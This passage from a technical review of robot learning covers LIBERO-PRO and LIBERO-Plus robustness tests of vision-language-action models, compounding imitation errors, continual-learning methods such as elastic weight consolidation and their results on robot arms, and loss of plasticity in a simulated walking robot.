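|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects restyled | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Environment changed | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects moved | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Task altered | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The 21% for π0.5 averages very high and very low success rates. On LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials on four tasks and in none on the other six. A model that found objects by sight would probably have lost some success on every task. Perhaps the original motion still worked on the four successful tasks, though Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's greater tolerance of moved objects to a stronger architecture and broader training data. When they moved objects progressively farther, success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond 0.4 for π0.5.

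Position scores from different papers may come from different tests. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO contains two position tests and that its public leaderboard includes only one. The leaderboard test swaps the starting places of two objects and covers all 40 tasks, while the other test covers only LIBERO-Object.

### Ten thousand variants

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven features of the tasks, including the camera and the arm's starting pose. They generated 14,000 candidate variants and removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve. Each model attempted each of the remaining 10,030 variants once. The next table gives success rates for π0, which scored 94.2% on the unchanged tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 97.1%.

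| Feature | What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles | 6.0% | 31.9% |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the outside camera | 13.8% | 56.4% |
| Instruction | Longer or more indirect wording | 58.8% | 79.5% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a shifted target | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Background | Textures of walls and surfaces | 81.4% | 93.3% |
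| Lighting | Color, direction, highlights and shadows | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| All variants | | 53.6% | 69.6% |

Filtering the changes lowers these scores slightly. OpenVLA-OFT scored 37.2% with altered starting poses before filtering and 31.9% after.

π0 did far better on layout here than with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO, partly because many of the layout variants only add objects. Fei and colleagues tested the two kinds of layout change separately. For several models, including π0, extra objects made little difference, while shifting the target caused a large drop.

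A camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal because it travels with the gripper, so moving the outside camera does not affect its view. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored only 10.4% when the outside camera moved.

Combined changes also lower the success rate more than expected from their separate effects. In 2,000 trials of each condition, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57% of the time with a moved camera and 39% with a changed starting pose. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 22% for both changes together, but the model succeeded only 19% of the time.

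### Memorized motions

In one LIBERO-PRO task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a similar one from outside the training set, the model still succeeded. When they replaced it with alphabet soup, the arm reached for the soup in the same way. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. The motion stayed nearly the same even when they removed the target.

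These cases cast doubt on the high scores for restyled objects and reworded instructions. Neither change alters the correct motion, so a model could succeed while ignoring both the object's appearance and the wording. Such a model would fail if the task changed. When Fei and colleagues asked for butter in a scene where the training task had been to fetch alphabet soup, the arm fetched the soup. OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the original one.

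Fei and colleagues' results by suite suggest that models sometimes use instructions, although the study concludes that they tend to ignore them completely. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 53% on LIBERO-Goal. As *ManipScope* notes, the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, so the initial scene doesn't indicate which task to do, and the model apparently depended on the wording. The scene and the instruction may have acted together as a cue for one of the trained motions. If so, an unfamiliar pairing of object and action would cue the wrong motion, even if the model had encountered each separately.

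Another test supports this. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. The arm made movements like those from training instead of doing the two steps in order.

Such a cue is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right action in the training data but not elsewhere. ALVINN used the ditch beside the road as a similar shortcut. The models needed camera images to carry out their motions, but they did not reliably use them to locate the target. Success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time when they blacked out only the outside camera.

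### How errors compound

A memorized motion can be wrong from the first step. Robots also fail through covariate shift, in which one mistake leads to more. An image-recognition program that mislabels one photograph in a thousand makes 0.1 errors on average in a hundred photographs, because one mistake does not lead to another.

Suppose that a policy also has a 0.001 chance of error at each step of a 100-step task, but that an error takes the arm somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and it acts wrongly from then on. The chance that step t is wrong is the chance that the policy has left the familiar states by then, 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over the task gives the expected number of wrong steps:

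Σ (1 − 0.999^t) ≈ 4.9, for t = 1 to 100

That is about 5 wrong steps instead of 0.1. About 90% of runs contain no error, and the rest have 51 wrong steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected number of wrong steps to about 19, nearly four times as many.

The result depends on the assumption that the policy never recovers. If it always got back on course after five wrong steps, the expected number of wrong steps over 100 steps would be about 0.5. DAgger and Pomerleau's shifted camera images are so useful because they supply examples of recovery.

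Ross and Bagnell gave the original analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. In the example, this upper limit is 100² × 0.001 = 10 wrong steps, about twice the calculated number.

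Foster, Block and Misra refined this result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They showed that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, as it does when the robot either succeeds or fails. Performance then depends on the chance that the robot ever goes wrong, which is 9.5% in the example. Under certain conditions, training can reduce this chance at a rate that does not depend on the length of the task.

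Robots' commands are continuous, though, which can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system naturally dampens disturbances. This result doesn't necessarily apply to policies that commit to several commands at once, which may help explain why such policies work well in robotics.

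Compounding errors probably matter more in LIBERO when the arm starts from a new pose than when an object is swapped. With a new starting pose, the target stays where it was, but the arm has to approach it along an unfamiliar path and has more chance to drift. After a swap, a memorized motion fails even if the arm executes it perfectly.

### Scores since then

By late 2026, several models trained only on the standard demonstrations scored above 80% on LIBERO-Plus. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% and *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%. The next table gives some results by feature. The results for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy come from *CogACT2* (2026), those for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from *PLaW-VLA* (2026).

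| Model | All variants | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.4% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 84.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.2% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| PLaW-VLA | 72.7% | 41.5% | 73.5% | 89.9% |

Camera changes remain a common weakness, though not for every model. ZimaBlue scored only 58.1% on them. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% with a moved camera but only 53.5% with altered lighting, and 69.2% overall.

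Some of the apparent progress since 2025 is not new. π0.5 was already available when LIBERO-Plus appeared, but Fei and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Results for the same model can also vary widely. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists two totals for π0, the original 53.6% and 69.4% from a rerun in which the camera score rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. The paper reports a total of 87.8% for its own model, the highest of these, but averaging that model's scores for each feature, weighted by the number of variants, gives only about 83%.

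In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence of an improvement, because they kept the architecture and data fixed. One model had learned to generate an image of the near future alongside its actions. When they had it predict a compact encoding of that image instead, its success rate on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 65.3% to 80.0%, so a model can become more robust without demonstrations of the changed scenes.

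LIBERO-PRO has proved harder. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports 93.0% success with reworded instructions, but 18.1% with moved objects and 21.5% with altered tasks. *PREM* (2026) added a memory to π0.5 and raised its success with moved objects from 25.7% to 43.1%. Most of this gain came from LIBERO-Object, where success rose from 16.2% to 67.4%.

### Training on changed scenes

Models trained on changed scenes should be compared separately, because the test is then partly in-distribution. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and extra objects. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees.

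Fei and colleagues made the new demonstrations by replaying the original actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. This method works poorly once the target has moved, so changes that call for a new motion are the hardest to add to the training data this way. The new demonstrations included no shifted targets or changed starting poses, and success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

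Varied training data also raised *ZimaBlue*'s score on camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%, which accounts for essentially all of its 5.3-point overall gain. The training method also matters. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained on the normal view succeeded 16.8% of the time with a moved camera. Training on varied views raised this to 74.7%, but success with the normal camera fell from 91.1% to 78.7%. Rendering the same moment from two viewpoints and training the model to act consistently in both gave 87.2% with a moved camera, with no loss on the normal view.

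### Reasoning before each movement

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations to teach Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that accepts images and reasons in text, to control a robot arm. At each turn, the model receives camera images and the arm's current state, reasons about the task, and outputs the gripper's next position and orientation. Ordinary control software moves the arm there before the next turn. The researchers trained the model on the standard LIBERO tasks and rewarded only success.

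Practice raised its success on those tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%, still well below π0.5. On LIBERO-PRO, however, it came out ahead on average:

| Change | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| Task altered | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Objects moved | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| Instruction reworded | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| Objects restyled | 60.2% | 96.0% |
| Average of the four changes | 62.1% | 53.3% |

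The reasoning model does better only on the two changes that require a different motion. π0.5 is clearly better when the trained motion still works, so the average depends on the mix of tests. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the cameras see, π0.5 leads by 23.5 points. The π0.5 figures for LIBERO-PRO come from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tests, but *PREM* reports a similar figure for moved objects, 25.7%, so a rerun would probably not change the comparison.

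Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, pretraining and the kind of commands they output. Practice could also have helped, because it exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely show. This model does need its reasoning, since success on the standard tasks fell to 21.9% when Tang and colleagues cut the reasoning from about 3,230 tokens per turn to 860.

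Other systems that rely on language models also do well when objects have been moved, but their scores are harder to interpret. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a planner with nine billion parameters directed a VLA and succeeded in 71.0% of 800 attempts with moved objects or altered tasks. The VLA alone succeeded in 50.0%, far above π0.5's average of 11% on the same two kinds of change, so it already had much of the advantage over π0.5 without the planner. *SCOPE* (2026) reports success rates of 92% to 100% on every LIBERO-Object task with moved objects, using agents that write and revise control programs. If the agents revise their programs on the changed tasks, these rates reflect practice as well as generalization.

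Tang and colleagues also tested their model on a real two-armed robot that it had not been trained on. After further training on two tasks in another simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the original Qwen model failed in all 30. Its main drawback is that it takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each movement, even on a fast data-center chip, which is too slow for a robot that has to catch its balance.

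## Protecting the weights that old skills depend on

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a network on a new task without storing data from the old ones. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks, then pulls the important weights toward their old values whenever new training moves them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and used it to teach one network several Atari games. In large robot models, however, EWC hardly reduced forgetting when the models learned by imitation, and it mainly made them worse at the new tasks when they learned from practice.

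The idea comes from synaptic consolidation. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the dendritic spines that carry them (small bumps on a neuron's branches) grow larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which the enlarged spines lasted for months while the mouse learned other things, and erasing them made the mouse lose the skill.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

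The derivation of EWC treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let D_A be the old task's data and D_B the new task's. If the two sets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right measures how well the weights explain the new data, and equals the negative of the new task's loss, L_B. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The middle term, the posterior for task A, contains all the information from task A. It is high for weights that do well on A and low for weights that do badly, and it serves as the prior for task B. An engineer who could store this posterior exactly would no longer need task A's data.

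No one can do that for a real network, so EWC makes two approximations. It first replaces the posterior with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, centered on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. The bell should be narrow in directions where a small change ruins performance on A, and wide where a change does no harm. The Fisher information matrix F measures this sensitivity:

F_ij = E[ (∂ log p(y|x,θ)/∂θ_i) · (∂ log p(y|x,θ)/∂θ_j) ]

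Here x is an input from task A, and y is an output drawn at random from the network's own predictions for x. Near a minimum of the loss, F equals the matrix of second derivatives, but it takes only first derivatives to calculate. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the loss for the new task becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i Σ_j F_ij (θ_i − θ*_i)(θ_j − θ*_j)

The strength λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Engineers tune it, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for the Atari games.

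The second approximation is there because F has an entry for every pair of weights. ALVINN's 4,950 connections would need 24.5 million entries, and a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10¹⁸. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number F_i for each weight:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Each term acts like a spring that ties a weight to its old value, and F_i sets the spring's stiffness, which explains the word "elastic". For each weight, the method stores only two extra numbers, the old value and the stiffness. A third task need not increase this storage, because two quadratic penalties add up to a single quadratic penalty. Estimating F_i also takes little compute. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes averaging the squared gradients over a sample of the training data, and 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10,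 a standard set of small photographs.

### Two tasks in two orders

The two-weight controller shows what the diagonal shortcut costs. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, and training on it ended at the weights (1, 1). Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −1. If the controller's outputs scatter around y with a variance of 1, F_ij works out to x_i·x_j, so all four entries are 1 for task A. The diagonal version therefore gives both weights a stiffness of 1. With λ = 1, the loss for task B is

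½(w1 + 1)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The minimum is at (0, 1). The output on A is then 1 instead of 2, and the output on B is 0 instead of −1, so the controller misses each target by 1. Tuning the strength λ does not help, because w2 stays at 1 and w1 becomes (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), so the two errors always add up to 2.

With the full matrix, the loss is

½(w1 + 1)² + ½(w1 + w2 − 2)²

Both terms are zero at (−1, 3), the point that solves both tasks. The off-diagonal entries record that task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so w2 can rise to compensate for a fall in w1. Separate springs cannot represent this relationship, so w2 stays at 1, where its spring holds it and task B never pushes on it. Any method that gives each weight an independent importance fails here in the same way.

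EWC can learn both tasks if they are taught in the opposite order. Training on B first takes the weights from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). Task B's input to w2 is zero, so the stiffnesses are 1 for w1 and 0 for w2. The off-diagonal entries are also zero, so the shortcut of ignoring them loses nothing. Plain training on A would then raise both weights by 1.5 and miss B's target by 1.5. With EWC, w1 returns to −1 and w2 rises freely to 3, which solves both tasks. EWC works well when the old task leaves some weights unused, and badly when that task depends on combinations of weights.

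F is defined using outputs drawn from the network's own predictions. *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning* (Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei, 2026) distinguishes it from the empirical Fisher information, which uses the training targets instead. At (1, 1) the controller's output matches task A's target exactly, so the gradient computed with that target is zero. The empirical version would therefore give both weights a stiffness of zero and leave task A unprotected.

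### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose one random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. A network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but left it too little freedom to learn the second. EWC instead scaled each weight's penalty by its Fisher information, an estimate of the weight's importance to earlier tasks. The network then learned new tasks while retaining the old ones, and its error rate rose only modestly as tasks accumulated. The improvement over equal penalties evidently came from these importance estimates.

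Each Atari experiment used ten games, drawn from 19 that a similar network could play at a human level when trained on a single game. The agent played them in random order and could return to a game several times. Each game's score was capped at 1, which meant human-level play, so the highest possible total was 10. The agent's total stayed below 1 without EWC. EWC let it learn several games, but it still scored lower than ten separate networks.

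Besides EWC, the agent in these experiments had a separate short-term replay store for each game, some game-specific parameters, and an additional model to recognize which game it was playing. EWC's penalty for a game took effect only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it. The results improved on earlier work, but they do not show that EWC alone can protect a policy.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the importance estimates by training an agent on one game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly affected weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much harm as the noise on low-importance weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights, and called this its likely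 main limitation.

### Importance tracked during training

EWC calculates importance once, when a task ends, so someone has to decide when that is. Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli published in 2017, keeps a running account instead. At every training step it multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight. With the sign reversed, the product is roughly how much the change lowered the loss:

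ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) · Δθ_i(t)

At the end of a task, synaptic intelligence divides ω_i by the square of the weight's total change, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. The result replaces F_i in a penalty like that of EWC. In the controller, the loss on task A falls from 2 to 0 while the two weights change at the same rate, so each gets a credit of 1. Their importances are equal again, and w2 stays at 1 when the controller trains on task B. Synaptic intelligence measures importance over the whole training path instead of at its end, but like EWC it scores each weight separately.

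A more recent method changes the speed of learning instead of adding springs. Neuroscientists use the term metaplasticity for changes in how readily a synapse can change, and Aguilar and colleagues imitate it in an algorithm called SynGAP. It keeps a running average of the Fisher information, so it needs no task boundaries, and multiplies each weight's gradient by

g(F_i) = 1 − tanh(c (F_i + λ)) + ε

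Here λ and ε are small constants, and ε ensures that no weight freezes completely. The factor c depends on the average importance across the network and on a setting τ. With τ = 0.5, a weight of average importance learns at about half of full speed, and a weight twice as important learns at about a fifth of full speed.

Slowing learning in important weights helps the controller when task B comes first. Weight w1 then has twice the average importance and w2 has none. If the importances stay as task B left them, training on A moves w2 five times as far as w1 and ends at about (−0.5, 2.5). The controller then misses B's target by 0.5 instead of 1.5. When task A comes first, only w1 receives a gradient from B, so w1 still falls to −1, but more slowly. Slowing important weights can shift learning to less important ones, but if no other weights can learn the new task, it only delays forgetting.

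Aguilar and colleagues tested SynGAP on image classification, not on robots. On CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes learned ten at a time, SynGAP's final accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 17.6% for replay and 6.8% for a version of EWC that also runs without task labels. Training on all the classes together gave 67.8%. On CORe50, a set of images of everyday objects, SynGAP reached 68.7% and replay 67.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. SynGAP also keeps a small store of old images, so these results do not show how well it would work without old data.

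### Synapses with several time scales

The Cascade model made a synapse's readiness to change depend on its history. Benna and Fusi proposed another way to do this in 2016. Their synapse consists of a chain of variables, which they picture as beakers of liquid joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker, u_1, is the synapse's visible strength, and learning acts only on that. Liquid flows through each tube toward the lower level, at the rate

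f_k = g_k (u_k − u_{k+1})

Here g_k is the width of the tube between beakers k and k + 1. Each beaker after the first gains what arrives from the one before it and loses what flows on to the next:

C_k du_k/dt = f_{k−1} − f_k

C_k is the size of beaker k, and the last beaker leaks. The beakers get larger and the tubes narrower along the chain, so later variables change more slowly.

Suppose that a synapse has two beakers, the second ten times as large as the first, and ignore the leak. Both levels start at 0. A short burst of training raises the first beaker's level, which is the visible strength, to 1. The liquid then spreads until the levels match at 1/11, or about 0.09. If training instead holds the strength at 1 until the second beaker has filled to the same level, and a short burst then knocks the strength back to 0, the levels settle at 10/11, or about 0.91. The synapse therefore loses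 most of a brief change and returns close to a value it held for a long time, without needing a signal that a task has ended or an estimate of importance.

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath applied the chain to reinforcement learning, first in 2018 to the weights of a network that estimates future reward, and then in 2019 to those of a policy. Each beaker becomes a complete copy of the network's weights. Gradient descent updates the first copy, and after each step the copies move slightly toward their neighbors.

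In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), Chua, Precup and Richards tested the method on simulated walking and running bodies, including a four-legged one and a humanoid. They changed the body's mass every ten episodes, following a noisy wave, so the physics drifted without clear boundaries between tasks. An online version of EWC outperformed methods that reset some of a network's weights to restore its ability to learn. The chain of copies outperformed EWC, especially on the more complex bodies.

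They did better still by changing what the chain protects. The usual network estimates Q, the total future reward of an action, in a single number. Successor features split the estimate in two:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

ψ is a list of predictions of how much of each feature the robot will encounter from now on, and w holds the reward value of each feature. Applying the chain to the weights behind ψ gave the best results under large changes in mass. Under mild changes, the chain worked best on the ordinary estimate of Q. Six or nine copies beat three. Much larger versions of the standard networks did not catch up, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

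These experiments measured reward during continuing training and did not retest old skills, so they are better evidence about steady learning under drift than about forgetting as measured by backward transfer. Similar masses also recurred along the wave, which favors a network that remembers, although the method's advantage held when Chua and colleagues used drifts without a regular period. The extra copies take time to update, and the method requires plain gradient descent. It becomes unstable with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps and is the usual choice for large models.

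### Gating by context

Another way to protect old weights is to use different ones for each task. In 2018, Masse, Grant and Freedman proposed context-dependent gating, in which a signal for the current task silences most of the network's hidden units, with a different random set silenced for each task. If each task leaves a fifth of the units in every layer active, it can use only 4% of the connections between two layers, because the units at both ends of a connection must be active. Another task will use only 4% of those same connections. Some overlap remains, and gating worked best when combined with a penalty like that of EWC or synaptic intelligence.

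Gating would also fix the controller. If task A could use only the second input and task B only the first, training would give w2 = 2 and w1 = −1, and each task would get its correct output. But the network would need a signal identifying the current task, both in training and afterward. CLARE, which gave a robot arm a separate adapter for each task, addressed the same problem with autoencoders.

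Brains may control learning at a finer scale than whole neurons. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports on a modeling study in which inhibition acts on individual dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. SyNergy (2026), a neuroscience research cluster in Munich, summarizes what appears to be the same study. According to its summary, the inhibition depends on context and lets learning be switched on in one dendrite at a time. A neuron can then belong to several overlapping assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that represent a concept, with each membership stored on a different branch. In the apparent preprint, *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, learning happens in individual dendrites rather than across whole neurons.

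The simulated network learned to combine sights and sounds, and a later area of the network used context to form separate assemblies for ambiguous images. Its gating differs from that in Masse's network because it controls which synapses may change, not only which units are active. Brains may use this mechanism, but no experiment has confirmed it, and neither version of gating was designed for a robot.

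### Simulated arms that learn one task after another

Continual World, which Wołczyk and colleagues published in 2021, became a standard test of these methods for robot control. A simulated arm learns ten tasks in sequence, such as hammering a nail and closing a window. The longer version, CW20, goes through the same ten tasks twice. The methods first tested on it used reinforcement learning, and the test was hard enough that their results differed clearly. A-GEM, which keeps some old data and blocks updates that would raise the loss on it, reached an average success rate of only 14% on ten tasks.

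PackNet, a method from 2018, removes the least important weights after each task, freezes the rest and reuses the removed ones for the next task. When the robot returns to an old task, the network uses only the weights it had for that task. PackNet reached 83% on ten tasks and 80% on CW20, with no forgetting. Protecting weights can therefore work for a robot arm, provided that the current task is known and the network still has free weights.

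EWC did badly in a recent comparison on the same tasks. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), He, Li and colleagues first trained a teacher for each task by reinforcement learning, then had one student network imitate the teachers in sequence. After ten tasks, the student ended at 16.8% with EWC, hardly better than the 12.3% it reached with no protection. Backward transfer was about −69 points with EWC and −70 without it. Because the student learned by imitation, these results do not show how EWC would do if the arm practiced the tasks itself.

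He and colleagues used the same procedure for 25 tasks in five groups of five. EWC finished at 35.9% and plain fine-tuning at 26.1%, but the EWC runs varied so much that the difference may mean little. After the first group, when there were no earlier skills to protect, the EWC runs averaged 39% and the plain runs 60%.

Their own method, continual policy consolidation, reached 69.4% on the 25 tasks, where the teachers averaged 81.6%. On Continual World it reached 93.2% on CW20 and 90.8% on ten tasks, where a 2025 method called SSDE reached 95%. The method stores less than a tenth of the teachers' demonstrations, chosen to be as varied as possible, and adds new modules to the student when the existing ones are all in heavy use. It also freezes the parts of the network that all tasks share. Despite the word "consolidation" in its name, it has little to do with synapses.

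He and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Success on the 25 tasks fell from 69.4% to 28.0% without replay of the stored demonstrations, to 57.2% without new modules, and to 64.5% without freezing the shared parts. Protecting weights by freezing them therefore raised success by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 41 for replay.

### EWC on vision-language-action models

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on imitation learning, without any data from earlier tasks. The next table gives the negative backward transfer (NBT) in percentage points.

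| Model and tasks | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| π0 on LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

EWC's best result was a 9-point reduction in forgetting, for π0 on LIBERO-Object. For GR00T on the same tasks, EWC did not reduce forgetting, and it lowered success on newly learned tasks from 96.4% to 82.6%. The penalty was strong enough to hinder new learning but did not protect the old skills, so a larger λ would probably not have solved the problem.

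The study's only explanation for the failure is the need to revisit old data, but the earlier examples suggest two reasons. First, a skill in a large network probably depends on combinations of weights, as task A did in the controller, and a separate spring on each weight cannot protect a combination. Second, the Fisher information describes the old loss only near the old weights, and imitation can push a model far from them, where the estimates may no longer be right.

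Replay avoids both problems because it recalculates the old task's loss at the current weights. In the controller, task A has a single training example, and its loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 2)², which is exactly the penalty that the full Fisher matrix gives. Storing that example takes only three numbers and protects task A as well as the full matrix does, while the diagonal fails to protect it. Real tasks need more than one example, but the comparison helps explain why a few stored demonstrations can protect a VLA better than a separate penalty on each of its billions of weights.

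The VLA that Hu and colleagues trained with LoRA and reinforcement learning forgot almost nothing even without EWC. On LIBERO-Spatial, adding EWC left the NBT about the same (0.7 points instead of 0.3) but lowered the average success rate from 81.2% to 66.1%. The model had started at 56.9%, so EWC prevented more than half of the improvement. The average also fell from 93.2% to 82.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 89.8% to 86.6% on the long tasks. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these drops, because Hu and colleagues tried several strengths for EWC and reported the best, while they did not tune plain fine-tuning at all.

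They attribute the loss to the constraint on the weights, which left the model less able to learn. This is probably right, but it doesn't fit well with the low Fisher energy they measured in the large model. Low Fisher energy is supposed to mean that new training barely changes the weights that old tasks depend on, so EWC's penalties on the other weights should be weak and interfere little with learning. Part of the explanation may be that Fisher energy is a relative measure, which doesn't reflect the size of the penalties after they are multiplied by λ, and that many weak penalties can add up to a strong constraint.

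## A simulated walker on ground that keeps changing

Loss of plasticity is the decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. A standard demonstration in robot control comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), in which a simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed repeatedly. Under ordinary training, its walking eventually collapsed. It kept walking when the researchers continually replaced the network's least useful units. However, later work suggests that the replacement may matter less than it seemed and that it can erase old skills.

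### The robot and its training

The robot, called an ant, has eight joints. Its policy network receives 111 numbers, 27 for the position and motion of the body and 84 for outside forces on it, and outputs a torque for each joint. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units each. At every step, the robot is rewarded for moving forward and staying upright, and penalized for large torques and hard contacts.

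Every 2 million steps, the simulator draws a new friction coefficient between 0.02 and 2. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.02 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 2. The policy has no direct reading of the friction and has to adapt its gait by further training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) give these details in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They reran the experiment 100 times with the original code.

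The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for robots. The robot acts under its current policy for a while, and a second network estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. Each action then gets an advantage A, which is how much better it turned out than expected. PPO adjusts the policy to maximize the average of

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

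Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the PPO objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 20% more likely in one round. This discourages sudden changes, but it does not discourage harmful changes that build up over millions of steps.

### The collapse

With standard settings, the ant learned to walk and then its reward collapsed. Grieco and colleagues report that the collapse came after 4 million "iterations". If they mean simulation steps, the friction had changed only about twice by then.

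Part of the problem was Adam, the optimizer that PPO normally uses. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average covers roughly ten updates and the second roughly a thousand. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. Ten updates later, the first average has risen to 6.9 but the square root of the second is only 1.4, so Adam takes steps almost five times their normal size. If both averages cover the same period, the steps cannot exceed their normal size.

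Making the two settings equal only delayed the ant's collapse, but adding weight decay (L2 regularization) prevented it. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each update, whereas elastic weight consolidation pulls weights toward their old values. In the 2024 study, the ant earned the highest reward when trained with continual backpropagation, which replaces units, and weaker weight decay.

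### What changes inside the network

*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) lists three signs that the 2024 study linked to loss of plasticity: inactive units, growing weights and less varied internal features.

The ant's network uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a unit has two incoming weights of −1 and its inputs are never negative, it always outputs zero, even after a small change to either weight. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent cannot make the unit active again. Researchers call such units dormant.

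Large weights slow learning because Adam limits how far a weight can move in one update. At the ant's learning rate of 0.0001, an update can change a weight of 0.1 by about 0.1%, but a weight of 10 by only about 0.001%.

Stable rank measures how varied the features are by roughly counting the independent patterns in the units' activity. If all 256 units in a layer rise and fall together, the next layer receives only one signal.

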